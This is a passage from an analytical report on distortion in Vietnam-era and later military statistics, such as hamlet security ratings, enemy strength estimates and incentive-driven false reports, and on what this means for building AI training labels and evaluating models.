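Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For the villagers, kappa is (68.9 − 66.8) / (100 − 66.8) = 2.1 / 33.2, or about 0.06. The study reported the 2.1-point difference but not kappa.

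Chance agreement was high partly because the test was lenient. If an adviser's worksheets averaged 3.5, the lowest possible B, any villagers' rating from 2.5 (the lowest C) to 4.5 (the lowest A) counted as a match.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases are alike. If 98 hamlets in 100 really are secure, two competent raters who disagree about three of them may get a low score. So a low kappa is a reason to look harder at the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the raters did badly. Here the correlation of .07 also suggests weak agreement. Pool and colleagues add that all their comparisons came out better than chance, and that the results as a group were therefore significant. That is fair, but "better than chance" is a low standard for numbers that went to the president.

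### Were the advisers inflating their ratings?

According to the study's summary, "The evidence indicates that advisors are not inflating their ratings." The body of the study reports that the advisers were more optimistic than the other sources overall, and "substantially more optimistic" about development. They were no more optimistic about security, and perhaps slightly more pessimistic.

In the paper's comparison of district averages, the advisers and analysts were within a grade of each other in 20 of the 28 districts. The adviser was more than a grade higher in seven and more than a grade lower in one. If errors in each direction were equally likely, at least seven of the eight mismatches would be optimistic only about 3.5 per cent of the time. For individual hamlets, the adviser's rating was more than a grade above the villagers' in 29.2 per cent of cases and more than a grade below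 it in 1.9 per cent.

Correcting for chance does not remove the advisers' lean toward higher grades, although the table can give that impression. Chance alone predicted 29.8 per cent of hamlets on the optimistic side, almost exactly what the study found. But that prediction is calculated from how often each group gave each grade, so it already includes the advisers' tendency to grade higher. The match shows that the optimism was not concentrated in particular hamlets. Correlation can't detect this kind of lean either, because *r* would stay the same if every adviser added a full grade to every hamlet.

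The optimism was also greater where the adviser had more hamlets to rate.

| Hamlets the adviser rated | Districts | Over a grade higher than the analysts | Within a grade | Over a grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 40–79 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 80 or more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Busy advisers saw less for themselves, but that may not explain the over-optimism, because visits and optimism were only weakly linked. Ten of the 17 advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets visited at least 80 per cent of them in a month, compared with one of the six with 80 or more. Two of the 12 advisers who visited most of their hamlets were over-optimistic, compared with two of the eight who visited fewer than 60 per cent.

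Other comparisons show larger differences. Six of the 12 advisers who knew no Vietnamese were over-optimistic, compared with one of the 16 who knew some. In the 19 districts without a civilian adviser on the team, seven advisers were over-optimistic, compared with none in the nine districts with one. The groups are tiny, and the authors warn that their results for the 28 districts seldom reached statistical significance. They also contradict themselves once, writing in one place that the optimists spent more time on their reports and in another that advisers who spent more time were less optimistic. The table supports the second statement.

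The summary cleared the advisers, apparently because Pool and colleagues used "inflation" in a narrower sense, to mean raising grades to look good to one's superiors. They had some evidence that advisers weren't doing this. Only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would take his ratings, and officers at province headquarters denied using a district's HES scores to judge its adviser. Two advisers said a South Vietnamese district chief had pressed them about particular hamlets, in both cases without success. Pool and colleagues also thought the advisers' optimism might sometimes reflect better knowledge than the interviews provided, which is possible.

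Most of this evidence consists of people saying they had been honest. The researchers also looked at how grades moved during an adviser's tour, and concluded that advisers were not trying to show progress because the rises were small. But in their table of average monthly changes by province, rises outnumber falls by roughly five to one. Hamlets may really have been improving, since the national ratings rose modestly during 1967. The same pattern would also appear if advisers reported good news and withheld bad news, and the researchers concede that they can't exclude "that downward movement is going unreported."

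The study is best read as showing an upward bias in the advisers' development ratings, but little sign of deliberate inflation in late 1967. A developer using the ratings as labels would have to account for the bias whether or not it was deliberate.

### Does timing explain the later verdict?

Moïse is much more critical in *The War in Numbers*. He writes that American and Vietnamese officers whose careers benefited from good news could influence the ratings, "and they often did so." He still thinks the HES was probably more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength.

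Both accounts could be right if the pressure began in 1968 or 1969, too late for the 1967 study to detect. When the interviews took place, the HES was less than a year old and many senior officers took little notice of it. Of the 18 province headquarters in the sample, four definitely emphasized the report to their district advisers, ten emphasized it a little, and four did not emphasize it at all. Pool and colleagues expected this to change. They warned that if headquarters began to stress the ratings, advisers might take this as a call to show progress, and superiors who knew little about a district might start to judge its adviser by his scores.

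The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown it is correct. Moïse does not say when the officers pushed the ratings up. To test the explanation, someone would need interviews from 1969 or later, conducted the same way as the earlier ones, and would have to compare the gap between advisers and villagers in the two periods.

Both accounts could also be true of the same period. The study examined whether Vietnamese officials pressed advisers over their grades, and found that they almost never did. But a district chief who wanted his hamlets to look safe could falsely tell the adviser, who relied on him for information, that the guerrillas had left. The adviser would then rate honestly, report no pressure, and still pass on an inflated grade. In that case, officers would have influenced the ratings in 1967 too, though the interviews were unlikely to detect this.

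### Asking for facts instead of grades

According to NARA, the study showed that advisers did not all use the same standard to turn facts into letter grades. The Pentagon addressed this one problem with a new version, HES70, whose data begin in July 1969. Advisers now answered multiple-choice questions of fact, some monthly and others quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade. Experts had judged how 19 aspects of pacification should count, and the program applied their judgement in the same way everywhere.

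The program used Bayesian probability, a method for revising a belief as evidence comes in. In its simplest form, and with invented numbers, it works as follows. Before reading any answers, the program treats a hamlet as equally likely to be a B or a D. Experts have judged that guerrillas collect taxes in 10 per cent of B hamlets and 60 per cent of D hamlets. The adviser reports that they do collect taxes in this one. The probability that the hamlet is a D becomes

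(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

The next answer revises that figure again, and so on through the questionnaire.

This was an improvement, because two advisers who gave the same answers would now get the same grade, and the clinic down the road would no longer be an E in one district and a better grade in the next. But it did not correct false answers. If the guerrillas do collect taxes but the adviser has heard otherwise and answers "no", the same calculation will give D a probability of only 0.31 and make B more likely every time.

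Each change of method also made it harder to compare one year with another. NARA dates the end of the old ratings to December 1969, so the 81 per cent of hamlets rated relatively secure in January 1970 would come from the new system, and the change in scoring may explain some of the rise over the previous year. An analyst can check this, because the two systems overlapped for the last six months of 1969. In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring again to give more weight to political matters such as terrorism. After the American advisers left, Vietnamese officials supplied the answers, under much the same column headings, until the data end in January 1974.

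### The same test on AI training labels

Developers who need labelled data often have several people label the same items, and they report how well the labellers agreed, commonly as a kappa. If the labellers disagree a great deal, many of the labels are unreliable, because at least one labeller must often be wrong. High agreement is harder to interpret because labellers who rely on the same flawed evidence can make the same mistake, as with the two inspectors who read the same padded roster. Similarly, three analysts with the same aerial photograph may all call a bridge intact because its cracked pier doesn't show from above.

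Written instructions can produce the same effect. If every adviser in Vietnam had relied on the worksheet alone, they would all have given an E to hamlets near a good clinic, and their agreement would have risen. When a developer tightens the labelling guidelines until kappa improves, the new guidelines may have cleared up a real confusion or taught every rater the same mistake, and kappa would rise either way.

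Two AI labellers that are copies of one model, or that were trained on much the same text, are likely to share some of their errors. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned about the event separately.

Developers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, which discards the minority's answer. This works well when the labellers have the same evidence and make independent mistakes, but badly when one of them knows something the others don't. In the hamlet ratings, the adviser's entries on misconduct by friendly troops bore no relation to what villagers and hamlet chiefs reported, even though the villagers had experienced the misconduct themselves. An evaluator who finds a gap like that should find out what each rater could see before deciding whose answer becomes the label.

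## Finding what was never counted

The students who tested the hamlet ratings in 1967 stayed out of the most dangerous hamlets, and more interviews in the safer ones would not have filled that gap. Selective recording leaves gaps in data that depend on what was easy, safe or welcome to record. Tracing or a second observer may expose the false entries created by reporting inflation, but every entry in a selective record may be true, so an evaluator has to work out which cases should be there and are missing.

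### When every entry is true

*The War in Numbers* describes South Vietnamese coastal patrols that moved to crowded waters to search more fishing boats, an example it takes from the memoirs of a Vietnamese officer who had commanded them. An inspector who checked and confirmed a month of their search reports would have found no fraud, but he would have learned nothing about the waters the patrols had left. If the searches turned up few weapons, either few were coming in or the patrols were in the wrong place. Plotting the searches on a chart would have shown him which stretches of coast had not been searched.

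A definition can also leave cases out. MACV's figures for South Vietnamese combat deaths, for example, omitted men who died later of their wounds. Adding them raised the total for 1966 by 26 per cent, from 9,469 to 11,953, but the total for the first eleven months of 1967 by only 19 per cent, from 9,641 to 11,513. An analyst who scaled up the 1967 figure by the 1966 ratio would have overestimated the deaths by about 660.

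The low figures encouraged Americans to complain that South Vietnamese forces were not doing their share of the fighting. The undercounting also recurred after it had been discovered. Moïse writes that after MACV left, the small office that replaced it underestimated South Vietnamese combat deaths by roughly a factor of two.

### The dispute over enemy strength

The most serious gap was in the count of the enemy. MACV kept an "order of battle", a list of enemy units it considered confirmed, with the estimated strength of each. When its officers first compiled one in 1962, they listed about 20,000 troops and guessed that there were also at least 100,000 guerrillas and militia. They knew the list was incomplete, because they usually got reliable information about a new unit long after it had formed.

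MACV later put more analysts on the regular units but hardly studied the rest. Its figure for guerrillas and militia reached 112,760 in May 1966 and stayed there until October 1967. Its figure for political personnel stayed at 39,175 over the same period. A table in the CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968) gives MACV's total from this period as 294,240, of which these two figures made up 52 per cent.

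Meanwhile allied troops were overrunning enemy headquarters and capturing documents that indicated a much larger force. Ford, a former CIA officer, writes in his history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who studied the documents, had concluded by December 1966 that the total was 600,000. Many of Adams's colleagues thought he was too sure of his number but agreed that MACV's was far too low. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000.

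MACV's intelligence staff had also found the problem. That month its chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for political personnel and raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half, which would have added at least about 95,000 to the total. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, so he blocked the change and ordered his staff to reconsider.

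That summer the intelligence agencies met to write a joint estimate for the president. By Moïse's account, even the lowest figures MACV's analysts could argue for were heading towards a total well over 400,000. The official total, which the press already had, was 297,000. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would reject any total above "the current strength figure carried by the press." On 20 August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that counting the militia would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000. He warned that newsmen would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase, and he proposed leaving the militia out.

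In September George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, led a delegation to Saigon to settle the matter. He cabled home that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, told him that putting a number on the militia would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000." Carver gave way after three days of argument. Participants disagree about whether his director, Richard Helms, had ordered him to. Walsh (1975) denies any such order and sets out the figures in a CIA background paper answering Adams's later accusations.

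| Category | Washington draft, August | MACV | Published estimate, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular units | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Service troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political personnel | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Militia and similar groups | 120,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

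The two sides nearly agreed on the number of regulars. Their totals differed by 133,000 to 193,000, and the militia accounted for 120,000 of the difference. Leaving the militia row blank therefore removed most of the disagreement without anyone having to show that the militia did not exist.

MACV went further in its own monthly summaries. The total for September was 295,840. In October the figures for guerrillas and service troops rose significantly, but MACV no longer included the militia or the political personnel, so the total fell to 235,852. Anyone who saw only the totals would have thought the enemy had lost a fifth of his strength in a month.

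Even Ford, a historian of the dispute, seems to have been confused by the changing categories. Ford writes that the November estimate put the enemy at 208,000 at most, substantially below what the parties had agreed in Saigon. But the 208,000 covers only regulars and guerrillas. With the service troops in Walsh's table, the military total was 223,000 to 248,000, almost exactly the figure agreed in Saigon.

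### What each side had right

MACV had respectable reasons for not counting the militia. They were part-time, MACV thought they mattered little militarily, and the evidence on their numbers was poor. MACV also required strict proof before listing any unit, such as prisoners or a certain number of documents from the unit's headquarters. The CIA's *The Vietnam Situation* (1967) compared the result to a house's tax valuation, which tends to be low, whereas a commander needs something closer to the sale price, meaning the force he may have to fight.

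Abrams also had a point about the newsmen. In March 1968 the CIA itself explained that its estimates were higher mostly because earlier counts had missed people, not because the enemy's forces had grown. A reporter who saw 297,000 one month and 430,000 the next could easily have overlooked this. But MACV could have published the old and new series side by side, with an explanation.

The CIA's officers accepted that the militia were not part of the combat threat as MACV defined it. They still wanted the militia in the estimate because the United States had to cope with the whole organisation, and Carver said the Vietcong quite often gave such people combat tasks. The text of the published estimate did mention that the militia might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966, but Ford doubts that senior readers took much notice, because there was a table of hard-looking numbers at the front.

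MACV had counted the militia for years and proposed to stop when better evidence was about to raise the number, which makes its argument from definitions less convincing. The political scientist James Wirtz nevertheless sees the dispute as one about who counted as a combatant, and suggests that MACV may even have overestimated the enemy's combat forces. Moïse calls that suggestion "preposterous" in an annotated bibliography of the dispute.

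The dispute went to court after a 1982 CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of conspiring to understate enemy strength. He sued for $120 million but dropped the case early in 1985, shortly before it was due to go to the jury. McChristian and the colonel who had run the order of battle had just testified against him. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Tell Admiration for General* reports that most of the jurors were leaning towards CBS, and that the judge thought it might be best to leave the verdict to history.

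### The missing regulars

MACV also missed many North Vietnamese regulars, although nobody disputed that they belonged in the count. Its order of battle for 31 January 1968, when the communists launched the nationwide Tet offensive, showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. Within a month the responsible officers had quietly raised the figure for that date to 77,800, and by July they put it at 93,501, which meant the first count had missed 40 per cent of the force.

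CIA analysts tried to work out where the missing men were. In a memorandum, *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong Main and Local ...*, they compared the 115,016 regulars of both armies on MACV's list with their own estimate of 158,000 to 164,000. They found the difference in three places:

- About 22,000 men served in units, including two whole divisions, that had not yet met MACV's standard of proof.
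- Another 10,000 to 11,000 belonged to small units, such as sappers and scouts, that the list mostly omitted.
- MACV's bookkeeping probably lost 11,000 to 16,000 more. Some were support troops, and others were away from their regiments at schools or convalescent camps. One school had 422 trainees whom MACV apparently counted neither there nor in the units that had sent them.

The estimate for the small units shows how an evaluator can work out roughly how many people a count missed. The analysts had captured documents covering 33 of the Vietcong's 225 districts, with an average of 18 such specialists in each. Multiplying 18 by 225 gives 4,050 men at district level. This is rough, because the districts whose papers the allies captured may not have been typical, but it is better than the figure of nearly zero on MACV's list.

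MACV also recorded losses faster than replacements. It subtracted the reported dead from a unit's strength soon after a battle, but generally added men only when a prisoner or captured document revealed a new strength. Otherwise, it assumed replacements after about 90 days. Late in 1967 it cut its estimate of the Vietcong's 273rd Regiment from 1,750 men to 1,200 based on body counts. A Vietcong report from 27 January 1968, which the allies captured by chance, listed the regiment's strength as 1,802. Any inflation in the body count would have increased the error.

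The problem grew after Tet. The CIA complained that MACV was deducting all reported dead from the categories on its list, although some of them must have belonged to groups it had left off. MACV added about 20,000 newly accepted North Vietnamese troops, but its total still fell by about 21,000.

Pressure from superiors, as well as method, shaped the estimates. As early as August 1967, Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength must fall steadily, because he was convinced that the enemy's strength was in fact falling. Moïse says that the pressure soon affected estimates of North Vietnamese regulars as well. The surviving figures do not show how much of the January gap came from pressure and how much from slow bookkeeping.

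### Putting limits on a gap

The hamlet ratings had gaps as well. If the Vietcong controlled a community completely, the South Vietnamese government might not recognise it as a hamlet, and it would then be missing from those with a VC grade. The first report covered 11,830 hamlets in January 1967, and over the following months the Americans found hundreds that were missing from the government's lists.

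MACV also listed hamlets that had no grade, in a category called "Other". Moïse thinks that in most cases the people who were supposed to rate them had not done so. Of the 11,347 hamlets with a grade in January 1969, 6,851 (60 per cent) had an A, B or C. Another 1,668 had no grade.

An evaluator can calculate how much these 1,668 could matter without guessing what they were like. The lowest possible share assumes that none of them deserved an A, B or C, and the highest assumes that they all did:

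lowest = 6,851 / (11,347 + 1,668) ≈ 53 per cent

highest = (6,851 + 1,668) / (11,347 + 1,668) ≈ 65 per cent

The range is about 13 percentage points wide because about 13 per cent of the listed hamlets had no grade. Calculating the range for earlier months as well shows which changes in the ratings could be due to missing grades.

| Month | Hamlets graded A–C | Share of graded hamlets | No grade | Possible share of all listed hamlets |
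|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | 5,331 of 11,846 | 45% | 916 | 42–49% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 of 11,563 | 40% | 1,160 | 37–46% |
| January 1969 | 6,851 of 11,347 | 60% | 1,668 | 53–65% |

The range for January 1969 lies entirely above the other two, so ungraded hamlets can't explain the improvement. The ranges for January and May 1968 overlap, so these totals alone do not prove that the fall after the Tet offensive was real. It probably was, since the communists did gain territory.

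These limits assume the grades are correct, so they don't account for advisers who graded too optimistically. They also cover only hamlets on the list. If another 687 hamlets were missing from it and none was secure, the lowest possible share of secure hamlets for January 1969 would drop from 53 to 50 per cent.

The number of ungraded hamlets rose from 916 to 1,668 over a year in which government control expanded, so danger to raters is unlikely to be the only reason hamlets went ungraded. This weakens the case for assuming that ungraded hamlets were no safer than the rest, which would lower the top of the January 1969 range to 60 per cent. The last grade each hamlet received before it dropped out would be a better guide to its safety.

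### Signs of a gap

An evaluator usually has no list of what is missing, but the record itself may contain clues:

- **A figure stays the same to the last digit for months.** A guerrilla force at war does not number exactly 112,760 for seventeen months. Somebody is copying the old figure forward.
- **A category vanishes.** The evaluator should recalculate the total before and after with the same categories, and ask who removed one and when.
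- **A total moves when it should be fairly steady.** The graded hamlets had 13.7 million people in May 1968 and 10.8 million in January 1969. The countryside is unlikely to have lost nearly three million people in eight months, so the coverage of the ratings had probably changed.
- **There is a zero where there must be something.** MACV listed North Vietnam's 325C Division with no support units at all. A prisoner said that it had anti-aircraft, engineer, signal, transport and medical battalions, without which it could hardly have operated.
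- **The gaps match danger.** If a road has no reports of ambushes, it may be safe, or everyone may have stopped using it. Comparing the reports with a record of where patrols went can separate the two.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose that only 20 per cent of the ungraded hamlets in January 1969 were secure, against 60 per cent of the graded ones. The error from ignoring them is

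error = share missing × (rate among recorded cases − rate among missing cases)

or 0.13 × (60 − 20), which is about 5 percentage points. The number of reports does not appear in the formula. If advisers had rated the same 11,347 hamlets every week instead of every month, they would have reduced the random error in the ratings but left these 5 points untouched. The result would have looked more precise and been just as wrong. A model trained on the extra ratings would likewise have seen no more of the missing hamlets.

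To fill the gap, an evaluator needs a source that covers the missing cases. Hospital deaths did this for the South Vietnamese casualty figures, and captured papers did it for the Vietcong militia. Such a source has its own gaps, since allied troops could capture papers only from headquarters they had reached. It is most useful when it misses different cases from the original record.

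## Working out what the reporter gains from the number

Some gaps in a record exist because reporting is a nuisance. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American junior officers had to make a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, for every contact with the enemy. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College monograph, quotes a senior officer who said that people left contacts unreported because they thought the storyboards useless and didn't want the hassle. One captain did send his, but after a couple of months he was cutting and pasting from old ones. A map drawn from these reports could show an overworked lieutenant's sector as quieter than it was. An evaluator can often predict errors like this by working out what the reporter gains from a number and what he risks by giving a false one.

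### Why honest officers send false figures

Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never sent a false report, but about twenty minutes later described how they "fudged" figures or "checked the box".

Officers file false reports partly because they cannot meet every requirement. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. A commander who used every available day could have completed about 86 per cent of the training, but superiors seldom accepted an admission of failure. If such companies all report 100 per cent, many of the reports must be false, regardless of the officers' character.

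The officers found ways to cope. In one unit, each nine-man squad had its smartest member take an online course nine times to get a certificate for every man. A colonel recalled that his brigade commander's weekly report was due on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The battalion commander knew that the companies were therefore describing events that had not happened yet.

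Officers who do this can still think of themselves as honest. Wong and Gerras attribute this to "ethical fading", a term from behavioural ethics for when people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place, but not the fiftieth. He would also find it harder to lie to his commander's face than to tick a box falsely on a form.

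A reporter may also falsify a number without seeking promotion. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Two*, a republished part of the monograph, Wong and Gerras quote a captain who changed a lieutenant's recorded distance from a bomb in a report on a possible brain injury. He did not want the lieutenant evacuated while one unit was handing over to another, because he believed that his soldiers would die without a leader. An evaluator who looked only for ambition would miss this case, and a medical dataset would contain a false distance.

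Officers were more careful with reports they thought mattered. One said people sent prompt, accurate messages when troops were in contact with the enemy or casualties needed evacuating, because they knew why headquarters wanted the information. The same firefight could therefore produce a good radio message and a worthless storyboard, so a developer who had both should start with the radio log. But this is the officers' own account of their honesty, and the interviews can't show how common any of these practices were.

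### When the metric steers the war

A number can mislead headquarters even if nobody lies. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, show how with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more. Their principal is the political and military leadership in Washington, and their agent is the force in the field. The model works like this:

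1. The principal chooses a metric, *p*, from the imperfect ones available.
2. The agent observes the state of the war, *ω*, which the principal can't see.
3. The agent divides a fixed stock of resources among possible actions, *a*, such as air strikes and development projects.
4. The action and the state of the war together produce a true value, *v*(*a*, *ω*), and a score on the metric, *p*(*a*, *ω*). The principal sees only the score.
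5. The war ends if the principal can be certain that the true value has reached its goal. Otherwise it continues, at a cost.

Blanken and Lepore assume that professional soldiers don't shirk, so the agent always makes its full effort and the only uncertainty is where that effort goes. Even a tiny reward, such as a medal or a better posting, is then enough to steer the effort.

They allow for aligned agents, which pursue the true value regardless of the metric, and misaligned agents, which pursue the metric either because they can't observe or understand the true value or because they have no reason outside the metric to care about it.

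In their example, the enemy is weak or strong, the force attacks directly or indirectly, and the goal is a true value of at least 10. This report adds the letters for the metrics.

| Enemy and attack | True value | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong, direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong, indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

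Under metric A, a misaligned force makes the right choice against both enemies, attacking a weak one directly and a strong one indirectly. But it scores 1 either way, so Washington can't tell a result worth 20 from one worth 5, and the war continues even after the force has reached the goal. Under metric B, the force chooses the wrong attack against both enemies, but a principal who understands its motives can work out from the score exactly what happened. Metric C does better because it leads the force to attack a weak enemy directly, and Washington can tell from the resulting score of 2 that the force has reached the goal.

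Blanken and Lepore's main result is about how a principal should divide effort between a metric's information and its incentives. If the principal knows the agent is aligned, all the effort should go into information. A principal who knows the agent is misaligned should work on both, up to the point where a little more effort on either would be equally valuable. If the agent is misaligned but the principal isn't sure of it, the principal will overestimate how close it is to its goal.

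Metric B illustrates this optimism. Suppose Washington wrongly believes that its force is aligned, and sees a score of 1. An aligned force would get that score only by attacking a strong enemy indirectly, which is worth 5. A misaligned force gets it by attacking a weak enemy indirectly, which is worth nothing. Washington thinks it is making progress against a strong enemy, when the enemy is actually weak and a direct attack would have ended the war.

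Blanken and Lepore take their historical contrast from a 1975 article by Steven Kerr. American draftees in the Second World War went home when the war was won, but draftees in Vietnam went home after a year, regardless of how the war was going. Blanken and Lepore argue that leaders in the Second World War understood how operations affected the enemy and knew that their forces shared their aims, so they could choose metrics for information alone. In Vietnam, leaders were unsure of both and chose metrics that encouraged harmful behaviour.

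The two wars differed in so many ways that they can illustrate the model but can't test it. Kerr wrote about the soldier at the bottom, but the agent in the model is the whole force, including generals whose careers did not depend on whether a draftee went home. The generals' own complaints about inflated body counts are better evidence of misalignment. The model also allows a war to end only in success, but the United States left Vietnam without succeeding.

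### What a false unit costs

Blanken and Lepore's model fits the coastal patrols well, because the patrols changed their behavior by searching boats in safe waters. Schwarzkopf's invented count of 250 dead fits less easily. False reports like his can be analyzed with a simpler calculation, shown here with made-up numbers.

Suppose a reporter earns *w* for every unit he reports, whether enemy dead or vehicles ready to drive. Adding *e* false units has an expected cost of *ke*²/2, which includes the risk of exposure and his own discomfort. The cost grows faster than the lie, because large lies are easier to spot. His net gain is

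*we* − *ke*²/2

which is largest when *e* = *w*/*k*. With *w* = 2 and *k* = 0.1, he adds 20 false units. The twentieth earns him 2 and adds 1.95 to his expected cost, while a twenty-first would earn 2 and add 2.05, so he stops. Doubling the reward doubles the false units to 40. Halving *k* has the same effect, which is one way to understand ethical fading: the reward stays the same, but lying becomes cheaper.

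The reporter adds 20 false units however many real ones there are. A reporter with 100 real units reports 120, and one with 10 reports 30. An analyst who divided every report by 1.2 would get the first right but credit the second with 25 instead of 10. The calculation works less well where superiors set a target, because a reporter then needs only enough false units to reach it. In that case, an evaluator should look for figures that bunch at or just above the target.

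Colombia provides evidence that both the reward for false reporting and the risk of punishment matter. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a period when the Colombian military had strong incentives to produce results. Soldiers killed civilians and passed them off as guerrillas, a practice known as "false positives". These killings were more common where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, since colonels have more to gain from promotion than generals. They were also more common where judicial institutions were weaker.

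In places with more colonels, local judicial institutions got worse during the same period, and security did not discernibly improve. If the incentives helped to weaken the courts, then raising *w* also lowered *k*, and false reports would have grown faster than the reward. An inspector who demanded to see a body would have found one, so to catch a false report he would have had to establish who the dead person was. Ukraine tries to raise *w* and *k* together by giving its units points only for verified kills.

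### Why the trend can be false

People often defend a biased series by saying that it still shows the trend: the level may be too high, but it is too high every month, so a rise is a rise. The defence depends on a condition that is easy to write down:

reported change = true change + change in bias

The last term disappears only if the bias stays constant. Continuing the invented example shows what happens if it doesn't.

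| Situation | True units | *w* | *k* | False units | Reported units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 120 |
| Reward doubles | 100 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 140 |
| Reward doubles while results worsen | 90 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 130 |
| Better checks double the cost of lying | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 110 |

When the pressure doubles, reported results rise from 120 to 140 although nothing has changed on the ground. They rise even if true results fall by a tenth. Better checks lower reported results, so a commander who cracks down on false reports may appear to be doing worse than his predecessor. If everyone exaggerates by the same percentage instead of the same amount, the percentage trend will be right only if that percentage stays constant over time.

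Pressure on reporters often changes on a schedule. Officers told Wong and Gerras that American commanders' ratings of the local forces they worked with followed the Americans' deployments. One colonel said ratings dropped to red when he arrived and went from yellow to green when he was ready to leave. A partner force that never improved would appear to improve during every tour. An analyst could remove much of this false trend by comparing each commander's arrival rating with the next commander's, if they all lowered the ratings by about the same amount when they arrived.

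Advisers can also produce a misleading trend through training. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Schrödinger's Security Partner*, many advisers said they taught partner forces to perform well on whatever headquarters measured. The advisers could then report their own success, even if the partners were no more willing to fight.

The same doubt applies to the hamlet ratings. The 1967 interviews can't show whether the advisers' optimism stayed constant in the years when the grades rose. An evaluator can test a series like this by listing the dates of new targets, changes of command and inspections, and checking whether the figures jump at those points. A jump shows which months most need an outside check, though it doesn't prove padding, because a new commander may really fight differently.

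### Making a number harder to game

*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022) separates measures of effectiveness from measures of performance. The paper comes from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. Measures of effectiveness capture the effect a commander wants, and measures of performance are proxies for it that are easier to collect and manipulate. The paper's examples include body counts and the readiness rates of modern fighter aircraft.

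The fighter rates show that pressure doesn't always produce false reports of success. In 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis told the services to get 80 per cent of certain fighters "mission capable". *The 80 percent directive* (2018), an opinion piece in Air Force Times, put the rates at the time at 49 per cent for the F-22, 55 for the F-35 and 68 for the F-16, and predicted that the services would meet the goal "at least on paper". The Air Force missed it. *The Bunker*, a newsletter from the government watchdog POGO, gives peak rates for 2019 of 68 per cent for the F-22, 74 for the F-35 and 75 for the F-16. Inflating the rates may have been difficult because pilots and mechanics can see whether an aircraft works.

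Even so, the definition was generous, since an aircraft counted as ready if it could perform just one of its missions. Defense One (2021) says the campaign had some benefits but argues that its narrow focus forced trade-offs that did not improve readiness more widely. The target could draw resources away from aircraft it did not cover even if nobody falsified anything.

Stumborg and colleagues make nine recommendations to analysts. To make a number hard to target, analysts should take data from someone other than the organisation being measured, collect it secretly or after the event, and vary the measures at random over time. When choosing what to measure, they should prefer measures of effectiveness, cover all the important characteristics of a system, and have colleagues try to game a proposed measure before anyone adopts it. For the data itself, they should agree on definitions that are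 hard to distort, avoid data that people have manipulated or easily could, and make new measurements instead of reusing old ones.

Some of this advice has drawbacks. Changing measures at random makes gaming harder, but it also interrupts the data analysts need to see a trend, so it would help to keep at least one measure fixed and collect it independently. The advice against harvesting old data is hard to follow in military AI because the Pentagon regards two decades of operational data as an advantage. New measurements can't replace all of that data, but analysts can use them to find which parts to distrust.

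Measures of effectiveness may also be hard to find. Small Wars Journal's *MOE as a Chimera* (2026) argues that the US Army demands them but has never built the analytical discipline needed to derive them. *The lethality paradox* (2025) warns that measuring a force's lethality may encourage its members to game the standard instead of developing the skill. Even a measure aimed at the right effect can be unreliable. The hamlet ratings were meant to measure government control, but they were easier to fake than a captured rifle. For training data, an evaluator may do better with a fact that someone can check, even a modest one, than with an ambitious but uncheckable judgement.

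Stumborg and colleagues also want organisations to train analysts to recognise Goodhart's law and to consider it during peer review. They suggest using an existing review because busy managers will be tempted to skip an extra one whose benefits come later.

A decision support system can change what reporters gain from a number. An officer told Wong and Gerras that when his unit arrived in a war zone, it listed equipment it had never lost as missing so that the Army would replace it. Software that allocated ammunition from status reports would give a battery a similar reason to understate its stock. If the developers trained the software on reports from before units had that reason to lie, the bias in the live reports would differ from the bias in the training data.

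## What a model learns from distorted reports

A model trained on field reports learns to predict what soldiers will report, which is the same as predicting what happened if the reports are accurate. If they aren't, the model can predict reports well but events badly. Testing won't reveal this if the evaluators score the model against more reports of the same kind.

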